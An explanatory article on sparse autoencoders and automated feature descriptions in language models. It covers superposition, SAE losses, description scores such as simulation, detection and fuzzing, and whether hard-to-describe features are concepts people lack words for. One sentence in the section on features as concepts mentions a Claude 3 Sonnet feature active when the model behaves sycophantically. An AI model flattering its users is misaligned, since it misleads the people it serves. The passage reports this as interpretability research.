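# Dictionary features in language models that resist natural-language description

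## How features are extracted from a language model and given descriptions

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes its predictions using long lists of numbers whose meanings no programmer chose. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple second network that splits the model's internal activity into many recurring parts called features. Another language model then reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". For many features, the description is a poor guide to when the feature is active, and the features don't capture all of the model's activity.

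### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In a typical layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. The individual units of the MLP are called neurons, and the obvious way to interpret a model would be to examine one neuron at a time.

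Trying to interpret neurons individually mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit vastly more that are almost perpendicular. If each concept has one of these almost perpendicular directions, a concept that is present makes some others look slightly present too. This interference does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most tokens. A neuron is a single axis of the space, and many concept directions have a small component along it, so the neuron responds to all of those concepts.

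In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, at angles to one another. They cautioned that it was very unclear how far this carries over to real language models.

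Superposition may not be the only cause of neurons with mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found such neurons. In their example, a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for one context, the other three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two contexts, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7. The researchers therefore stopped trying to train a model whose neurons each had a single meaning, and instead decomposed a model that was already trained.

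### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE treats each activation as the sum of a few directions from a long list, and training finds the list. For an activation $x$ and a dictionary of $M$ features, with $M$ usually far larger than the number of dimensions in $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The upper line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds learned offsets (biases), and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). This produces a sparse code $f(x)$ with one number per feature, most of them zero. The lower line is the decoder. Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its activity $f_i(x)$, to get the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$.

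Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make a loss as small as possible. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The sum after it is a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert_2$, the length of the direction, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to match.

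For a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser code typically means a worse reconstruction (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*). The penalty above makes the reconstruction worse than necessary, because it also shrinks the activity of features that should be strong. Two popular variants avoid this. TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest numbers in the code and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled them up to 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. JumpReLU SAEs, introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for each feature, set activity below it to zero and leave activity above it unchanged.

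The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. All three had an L0 below 300.

In a small example, the activation has three numbers, $x$ = (1.28, 1.54, 1.00), the dictionary has five directions, each of length one, and the TopK rule uses *k* = 2. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no biases, so each entry's score is its dot product with $x$.

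| Entry | Direction | Score | Activity after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.42 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | −1.54 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.03 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to 1 × (0, 0, 1) and gets (1.20, 1.60, 1.00). Subtracting that from the activation leaves an error of (0.08, −0.06, 0), which has length 0.1, and no dictionary entry points in its direction. Entries 3 and 5 have small positive scores only because of interference again, since five directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions. A plain ReLU would keep both scores and rebuild the activation as about (1.52, 1.60, 0.77), a worse fit with twice as many features. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 would set both to zero.

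A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Its features therefore break down what the layer does to an activation.

### How features get their descriptions

The loss has no term for readability, so a dictionary that nobody can understand can still score well if it is sparse and accurate. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely large dictionary with an entry for every direction could reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active feature per token, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The hope for readable features rests on the conjecture that the underlying variables of the world are sparse and that sparse features will tend to line up with them. Bricken and colleagues looked for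 a single measure of dictionary quality and found none satisfactory. One information-based measure did not generally track how interpretable the features looked. They relied instead on several signals, including reading the features by eye.

After training, each feature therefore has a number in a list but no name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained. It got its name because its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. It activates more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

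The method for naming features at scale came from earlier work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, responds to. They scored each explanation by how closely GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it alone. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI suggested that some neurons mix many concepts, and that others might stand for single concepts "that humans don't understand or have words for". SAEs are meant to separate mixed concepts, but the features they extract could still stand for concepts that people have no words for.

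Later work kept the explainer, which writes the description, and the scorer, which predicts a feature's activity from it. In a version that the research group EleutherAI published in 2024, the explainer gets snippets of text with markers around the tokens where the feature is most active. For one feature, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and a sensible description would be something like "idioms". The scorer then gets the description and new snippets, and has to identify the snippets on which the feature is active. This test has several versions, which do not all give high scores to the same descriptions.

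Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the procedure to SAE features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers. The features scored higher than single neurons, random directions and components found by standard statistical methods, although the lead almost disappeared by the final layer. The paper also lists descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary. Because the features are in arbitrary order, they are a more representative sample than the usual hand-picked examples. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" predicted its feature's activations fairly well. But even this early work included poorly described features. Predictions from "Actions performed by a subject or object" correlated negatively with the feature's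 actual activations.

Bricken and colleagues split the activity of the 512 neurons in a one-layer model into 4,096 features. One team member rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the rater had a confident and specific hypothesis about the typical feature. Features were also much easier to explain than neurons when Anthropic's Claude wrote and scored the explanations. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from a commercial model.

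Large dictionaries have too many features to label by hand, and for a while even automated labelling was almost too expensive. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost around $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline and the open model Llama 3.1. Many features need no description because they are dead. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 65% of features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

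*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) distinguishes input-based descriptions, which cover the text that makes a feature active, from output-based ones, which cover the words that the feature makes more likely. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, in which the explainer could see no interesting pattern. Judged by its inputs alone, it would have counted as a feature that resists description, but the tokens it promoted most were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words.

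*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis. A label based only on selected examples of activity has weak support. Stronger support requires that the label also survive counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones. Even a well-supported description does not establish that the model uses the feature as described, and a feature can be useful for steering a model even when the account of its mechanism is wrong. For tasks with a known target, it is often better to try simpler tools first. In one benchmark on controlling the language of a model's output, directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, while directions built from SAE features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues find the case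 for SAEs more compelling where a reusable vocabulary of features helps people discover things they were not already looking for. Features that nobody can interpret hinder this use the most.

### Poorly described features and reconstruction error

A poorly described feature is still a dictionary entry, with a number, a direction and an activity on every token. Researchers can look up the texts on which it is active, or set it to zero and see how the model's output changes. It lacks only a sentence that predicts its behaviour. Entry 1 in the toy example would be poorly described if no wording captured which tokens give it a high score.

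The reconstruction error lies outside the dictionary, so it has no list of typical texts on which the explainer could base a description. The error is different for every token. In the toy example it is the vector (0.08, −0.06, 0), but in real models it is much larger. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

A better explainer may improve a feature's description, but it does not change the reconstruction error. A larger dictionary usually reduces the error but adds more features that need describing. The error also complicates experiments. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that researchers who edit a feature and then run the model on the reconstructed activation alone also remove the error, so they cannot tell which of the two changes affected the output. Researchers can avoid this by adding the error back after the edit, which means the model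 still computes with a part of the activation that no feature accounts for.

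## What would show that a feature stands for a concept people have no words for

Some poorly described features may stand for concepts that people have no words for, as OpenAI suggested of certain GPT-2 neurons. A low description score alone can't show this, because a weak explainer or a badly trained dictionary would also produce a low score.

### What "resists description" means

Strictly speaking, any feature can be described, because someone could list every case on which it is active. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample of a million. Each position takes about 20 bits to record, so the full list takes about 20,000 bits. A ten-token phrase takes about 156 bits if each token is chosen from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. The list is over a hundred times longer than the phrase, and it doesn't help anyone predict where the feature will be active in a new document.

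A definition therefore needs a limit on length and a test on new text. A feature resists description, for a given reader, if no short phrase in words the reader already has lets that reader predict the feature's activity on new text. In symbols:

$$\max_{e \in V_R,\; |e| \le n} S_R(e) < s$$

Here $e$ is a phrase, $V_R$ is the set of phrases that reader $R$ understands, $n$ is the maximum length, and $S_R(e)$ is the description score that $R$ achieves using only $e$. Both $n$ and the pass mark $s$ are conventions. A feature that can't be described in 20 words may be describable in 60.

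The minimum description length principle gives a formal version of the preference for short explanations: among descriptions that do the job, choose the shortest. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a sparse code for every token, and the description length is the number of bits this takes. Over a large dataset the codes dominate, and their length per token is at most roughly

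$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits for each feature's strength, and $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to pick one entry from a dictionary of $D$.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 of them active per token, and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature is ever active, but identifying it takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper prints 13,993 because it multiplies two terms that its formula adds.) This dictionary is the list of cases in SAE form. It would rank above the ordinary SAE on sparsity alone, but its description is longer. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary SAE, which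 explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two schemes lose nothing.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared ones that had the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description length had features that looked like pen strokes, which can recur in many digits. The features of sparser SAEs resembled whole digits from the dataset, and those of denser SAEs resembled small fragments.

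These bits measure the code, not an English description of it, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a neighbour with no name in the same dictionary take the same number of bits to pick out. How hard it is to put a feature into words depends on the reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) splits the description length of an explanation into an objective structural part and a subjective part, which grows with the gap between what a component means and the concepts the reader already has. Resistance to description belongs to the subjective part, so a feature can resist description for one reader and not for another.

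Evidence on how people learn also gives some support for the limit on length. In *Comparing methods of category learning*, people learned categories better with a set of stimuli that had more compact verbal rules.

### The argument and its premises

The argument from a poorly described feature to a nameless concept has four premises:

1. The best available description predicts the feature's activity badly.
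2. The feature is a variable that the model uses.
3. The cases on which the feature is active share a property.
4. No short phrase in existing words expresses that property.

If all four hold, the argument concludes that the model has a concept people lack words for.

The premise about the best available description is the easiest to check and the quickest to go out of date. A score reflects one explainer, one prompt and one selection of examples, and a better description makes it irrelevant. The search for descriptions also has to cover the feature's effect on the model's output. For example, EleutherAI's feature that promoted "her" and "she" seemed meaningless when an explainer was given only the feature's inputs.

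The SAE's loss doesn't measure whether the model uses each feature, so the model may ignore some features. Description length doesn't fix this. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) credits it with reducing unwanted feature splitting, giving a principled way to choose dictionary size and making the explanation unique, but leaves open how to ensure that features affect the model's later behaviour.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) draws two conditions from existing theories of what makes an internal state represent something. The first is that the state carries information about the thing, as a unit does about cats if it typically fires in response to them. The second is that the system uses the state accordingly, so that amplifying the unit makes the system talk about cats or seek them out. Chalmers illustrates both conditions with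 a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers trained a classifier to read from the network's activations whether a square held a black tile. They then altered the activations to indicate a white tile, and the network made moves that suited a white tile.

That kind of test is hard to apply to a nameless feature. The Othello researchers knew what effect a white tile should have. Someone who amplifies a feature without a description can see that the output changes, but can't tell whether the change is the right one. People who had learned to recognise the feature's cases could perhaps judge whether the new output belongs among them.

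The premise about a shared property is trivially true if any property counts, since all active cases share the property of activating the feature. The property must be one that a person or another method could recognise without consulting the SAE, and the inactive cases must lack it. It needn't be a single trait that every active case has. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* gives the example of a category in which most objects are small, most are round and most are shiny, but no single trait determines membership.

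Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether the texts that activate a feature share a property, without using descriptions. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and so tell active examples from inactive ones, even if its meaning doesn't fit into a few words. In their test, a person sees five snippets of text, four on which the feature is active and one on which it isn't, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small open model and averaged 65%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

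People's accuracy at spotting the intruder correlated at 0.84 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same test, but only at 0.69 and 0.50 with two scores based on written descriptions. Noise in the human results can't explain the whole difference, because the same results went into all three correlations. The shared format of the human and Claude tests may explain some of it. How easily people can recognise a feature's cases does seem to differ somewhat from how easily they can describe them. But the test doesn't show that words are missing, because a person who spots the intruder may well have thought of a good phrase.

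The snippets that activate a feature most strongly may also share a property that weaker ones lack. In a variant of the test, all five snippets activated the feature, but one activated it much more weakly or strongly than the others. When one of the weakest was placed among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't both be on/off and have a single meaning.

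The last premise, that people have no words for the concept, is the hardest to establish because specialists or speakers of another language may have a word that the researchers don't know. A phrase may also describe a group of features but none of them individually. For example, if two features together track the day of the week, a reader may be able to describe the pair but not either feature alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that interpretable features need "independent additivity", meaning that an explanation of several features together is just the sum of their separate explanations. Where features lack this property, researchers need to look for a phrase that describes the group.

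### Three rival explanations

A feature's description can score low for three reasons. The explainer may have overlooked a phrase that exists. The dictionary may be faulty, so that the feature mixes unrelated cases or covers an ordinary concept with pieces cut out of it. Or people may have no word for the concept, which is the explanation the four-premise argument depends on.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy model to show how training can split ordinary concepts. Suppose that 10% of tokens are in French text, 10% are in text about food, and 1% are in both. A dictionary could have one on/off feature for French and one for food, or it could have three features: "French but not food", "food but not French" and "both". The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. Sparsity favours the larger one, which has an average of 0.19 active features per token against 0.20, but description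 length favours the smaller one, at 0.94 bits per token against 0.95. If the overlap rises to 8%, the larger dictionary takes only 0.69 bits, so description length favours it too. Sparsity favours the split in both cases, so training for sparsity can produce features whose descriptions include "but not".

The three explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers improved the explainer, retrained the SAE or showed people sorted examples.

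| Explanation | Better explainer | Retrained SAE | People see sorted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak describer | Score rises with a short phrase | A similar feature returns | They sort new cases well and can state the rule |
| Faulty dictionary | Score rises only with long lists, if at all | The feature disappears or gives way to ones that are easier to describe | They sort new cases badly, or miss the exceptions |
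| Missing word | Little change | A similar feature returns, still without a good description | They sort new cases well, but their stated rules don't help others |

No single test is enough. If a better explainer doesn't improve the description, the dictionary may be faulty or people may have no word for the concept. If the feature appears again in a retrained SAE, it is less likely to be an accident of training, but a faulty training method could produce the same error twice. The explanations can also combine, as when a poor explainer is given a feature that mixes several concepts.

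Showing people sorted examples is the best way to tell the rival explanations apart, and vision research has a method that could be adapted. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), people saw 18 images that strongly activated a unit and then chose which of two new images activated it more. They could do this without describing the unit in words. The researchers could make the task harder and test a more general understanding by choosing new images with less extreme activations. To test whether a word is missing, an experimenter would also ask the people who succeeded to write down their rule, then have new readers try the task with only that rule.

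People may fail to sort examples by a concept the model really has if it is too hard for them to learn. Their performance alone can't distinguish that case from a faulty dictionary.

### Three invented features

Suppose a feature is active on colour words, but not on colours in surnames, wines, football teams, traffic signals and forty other settings. The description "colour words" has high sensitivity but poor specificity. Adding a two-page list of exceptions predicts the feature's activity well, but no short phrase does, so the feature resists description by the definition above. This doesn't show that the feature stands for a concept people have no words for, because every exception has an ordinary name and the active cases share no property that the inactive ones lack. The most likely cause is the dictionary, in which other features may be active on the exceptions instead.

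A longer description can capture such a feature. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), which works with explanations built from logical operators, suggests that capturing some complex neurons would require longer explanations, even though these demand more of the reader.

A long list of exceptions can also be a sign that someone is describing a simple property in unsuitable words. Psychologists study categories whose boundary runs diagonally across two measurements, so that membership depends on both together. *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Roark and Chandrasekaran, 2023) gives an example of describing such a boundary one measurement at a time. One category of sounds is "low on temporal modulation except when it is not", and the rest of the rule is more convoluted, although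 the boundary is a straight line. Sorted examples can help distinguish a simple property like this from one with real exceptions. People who see enough examples could learn a diagonal boundary and apply it to new sounds, but with the colour feature they would learn "colour words" and then have to memorise forty exceptions.

Another invented feature is active on the names of rivers in the first 200 tokens of a document and on the names of musical instruments after that. It is modelled on "grue", a predicate invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, something is grue if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.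 But the first implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

An explainer can misdescribe the river feature in the same way. If all the examples come from the openings of documents, "names of rivers" fits them perfectly but fails later in the documents. Once someone notices the switch, a single sentence describes the feature exactly, so the premise that it resists description is false. People can understand the combination even though they have no word for it.

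Goodman showed that such predicates can't be ruled out for having artificial definitions. "Bleen" swaps the colours in the definition of grue. In a language with grue and bleen as its basic words, "green" means grue before *t* and bleen afterwards, so green looks like the artificial predicate. The two languages are symmetrical, so no rule about the form of a definition can pick one over the other. Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions, which he called entrenchment.

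The condition that a reader must "already have" the words makes the definition of resisting description depend on entrenchment, which is how established a concept is in human use. A concept that is natural for a model but that people have never used would therefore look just as gerrymandered to them as the river feature. Telling the two apart would require evidence about the model, such as whether it relies on the variable across many kinds of text.

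Suppose a feature is active on certain lines of dialogue. After seeing a hundred sorted examples, readers classify 90% of new lines correctly. When asked for the rule, they give conflicting answers, and new readers given only those answers do no better than chance. Better explainers don't help. When researchers amplify the feature, the model writes lines that the trained readers place in the active group. This feature satisfies all four premises and is the only one of the three that supports the conclusion.

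People do learn categories in roughly this way. *The Role of In-Group and Out-Group Facial Feedback in Implicit Rule Learning* cites the finding that people who memorised letter strings from an artificial grammar grew more sensitive to its structure but couldn't state its rules. In two experiments with 86 and 93 people, Roark and Chandrasekaran compared categories that follow simple rules with diagonal ones that learners can't easily put into words. Median accuracy was slightly higher on the diagonal categories (48% against 42% in one experiment and 42% against 38% in the other). Psychologists disagree about whether the two kinds of category involve separate learning systems, but the argument about the dialogue feature doesn't depend on the answer.

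In these real cases, though, someone can put the concept into words. The experimenters wrote the grammar, so they could state its rules. Roark and Chandrasekaran's everyday example is the difference between the sounds /b/ and /p/, which people hear easily but struggle to describe. A phonetician can explain that the vocal cords vibrate for /b/. The dialogue feature differs only in that no expert has found a phrase for it yet, so it supports the conclusion only provisionally.

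The results of a sorting test also depend on how closely the new cases resemble the training examples. According to the review *Categorization*, people who have learned a rule apply it to unfamiliar parts of a category even without feedback, while knowledge they can't state does not transfer. People could sort close cases correctly by resemblance alone, but a test with only distant cases could miss a category they have learned and can't describe. Reporting accuracy at several distances would avoid relying on either kind alone.

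### Whether people need new words, and whether features are concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. On their view, some concepts belong only to people or only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ. The paper cites a move that surprised top players, the 37th in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move may have reflected a general concept that no human had thought of. Researchers later extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, which suggests that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts.

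One proposal is to coin new words for machine concepts that people have no words for. A new word lets people refer to such a concept concisely and combine it with the rest of the language. It also guards against seeing human concepts where there are none. The name "sentiment neuron", for example, invites readers to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, which a newly coined name would not do.

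Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, given enough words, but argue that lacking a concise word still hinders communication. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would never form words such as "houseboat" or "courthouse". Description length quantifies this benefit of concise words. A definition, like a decoder, adds its full length only once, and each later use of the word adds little. A new word therefore shortens the total if people use it often enough. People rarely need to mention the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table, so they have no word for it.

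This is a good argument for new words, but it requires less than the four-premise argument does. One of their examples is the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which they gloss as "a sense of warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in a social context". English has no word for this, but the gloss may let a reader predict much of the word's use, so a feature for *gezelligheid* might not resist description at all. The dialogue feature is different because no definition would be enough, and people could learn it only from examples.

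Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts by arguing that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts. They also doubt that the components found by current interpretability methods are suitable to name, because nobody chose those components with human learning in mind. Being able to name a concept doesn't guarantee understanding it, and they think new words work best for concepts just beyond what people already understand. They don't claim that poorly described SAE features are machine concepts, and their general premise can't establish that any particular feature is one. Coining a word for a concept also doesn't mean that existing words can't describe it. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, models that had learned new words then described those words in English.

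Some definitions of "concept" rule out concepts without words. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknowns, treats a concept as something that a natural-language description picks out. That is a practical choice for people who want results they can read.

Chalmers questions a different step, the one from "feature" to "concept". One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is sycophantic. But a person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery, and the same could be true of a model. Sycophancy looks more like a disposition or a character trait. Other features might correspond to whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or to attitudes, such as uncertainty. Some may carry information useful to the network but not easy to interpret.

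This leaves a gap in the argument even when all four premises are true. The dialogue feature might reflect a habit in the model's writing that readers can recognise but nobody can name, without the model having any concept of it. To close the gap, researchers would need evidence that the feature represents something as well as influencing the output. Without that evidence, the premises support only the conclusion that the model uses a variable for which people have no short description. In discussing how to record an AI system's beliefs and goals, Chalmers does allow for propositions that neither people's language nor the system's own can express, and suggests that capturing them, even imperfectly, may take new notation.

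## How description scores are computed and what they measure

The argument for a nameless concept starts from a feature whose best description scores badly, so the strength of the argument depends on what the score measures. Scores differ in which texts the scorer sees and what it has to predict from the description. Many scores barely penalise a description that is too broad, which is a serious weakness because a typical SAE feature is inactive on about 999 of every 1,000 tokens.

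### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly a neuron or feature responds to every token of a passage. This is how OpenAI scored its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, which GPT-4 had based on the 20 passages, out of 50,000, on which each neuron was most active. As the scorer, GPT-4 got a description and a passage, without the neuron's activity, and gave each token a number. The score is the correlation between the predicted activity $s_t$ and the true activity $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

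$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are averages. Perfect predictions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The score measures only whether predictions follow the right pattern, so predictions that are all double the correct values still score 1.

Neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random passages may contain no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also tested descriptions on a mixture of the neuron's most active passages and random ones, and later studies of SAEs adopted the same mixture. Scores were still often low. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), gives an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one GPT-2 layer. OpenAI's researchers reached 0.718 in that layer by adjusting directions until GPT-4 could describe their activity well.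 The score therefore depends partly on the choice of direction.

The mixture of passages hides the errors of descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose that one "stop" in 20 follows one of these words, that half of these follow "don't", and that the feature is equally active each time. Over ordinary text, the broad description is wrong for 19 of every 20 uses of "stop", and its predictions correlate with the feature's activity at about 0.22, compared with about 0.71 for the narrow description. In the mixture, the most active passages all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and the few random passages probably don't contain "stop" at all. The broad description therefore scores close to 1, while the narrow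 one stays near 0.71.

### Detection, fuzzing and other cheaper scores

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the scorer has to rate every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduces five scores that use simpler tasks and need less compute. Four of them measure how well a description predicts whether a feature is active, ignoring how strongly. Since a feature is zero on nearly every token, most of its variation lies in whether it is active rather than in how strongly. For each feature, the main comparisons used 100 snippets of text on which it was active, spread evenly from weak to strong activity, and 100 on which it was inactive.

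In detection, the scorer sees the description and a few snippets and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each snippet. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gets about 0.5. Detection tests whether a description picks out the right kind of text, but not the right token. It also tends not to penalize descriptions that are too broad, such as "the word 'stop'" for a feature active on only some uses of the word, because a random inactive snippet rarely contains it.

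In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet have markers around them, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. This tests whether the description identifies the right tokens, but it can miss errors about context. One feature's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised marked verbs such as "is needed". It scored only 0.43 on detection because such verbs appear in so many sentences that the scorer couldn't tell which snippets activated the feature. Fuzzing also requires less precision than simulation. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the scorer to predict exactly which parts of the address activated the feature.

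Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and each snippet into vectors, so it needs no large language model. Snippets that activate the feature should have the vectors most similar to the description's. The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a random active snippet ranks above a random inactive one. This method works for topics but poorly for function words. A description of logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding. The simulation scorer correctly marked "plus" in several sentences. Another description, of words that express movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the active snippets involved motion, but the simulation scorer marked the wrong words in them.

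Surprisal scoring measures whether the description makes text that activates the feature easier to predict. The scorer computes the probability of each snippet after the description and again after the fixed phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A good description should raise the probability of activating snippets more than it does for non-activating ones. Paulo and colleagues think their version of this test needs more work, since it agrees least with the other scores.

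| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600–18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The costs assume Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, except for embedding. Human raters judged how well 81 descriptions matched the text on which the features were active. Fuzzing agreed best with their ratings, and it costs a fraction of what simulation does. The correlations are low enough that a feature can look well described on one test and badly described on another, and Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

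For a dictionary of 131,000 features from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. The model's neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token, scored 0.62 and 0.59. Features from Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Gemma's, at 0.81 and 0.83. SAE features are easier to describe than neurons on these tests, although Lamsiyah and colleagues note that dictionaries trained on untrained networks can reach similar averages. A quarter of the Gemma features scored below 0.63 on detection, not far above guessing.

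These scores also depend on which examples the explainer is given. One feature's strongest examples led to a description about buffers that protect one thing from another, which scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the feature's whole range of activity showed that it also responds to "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting description scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples worked better. They led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Across features, descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out text where the feature is inactive and worse at identifying text where it is weakly active.

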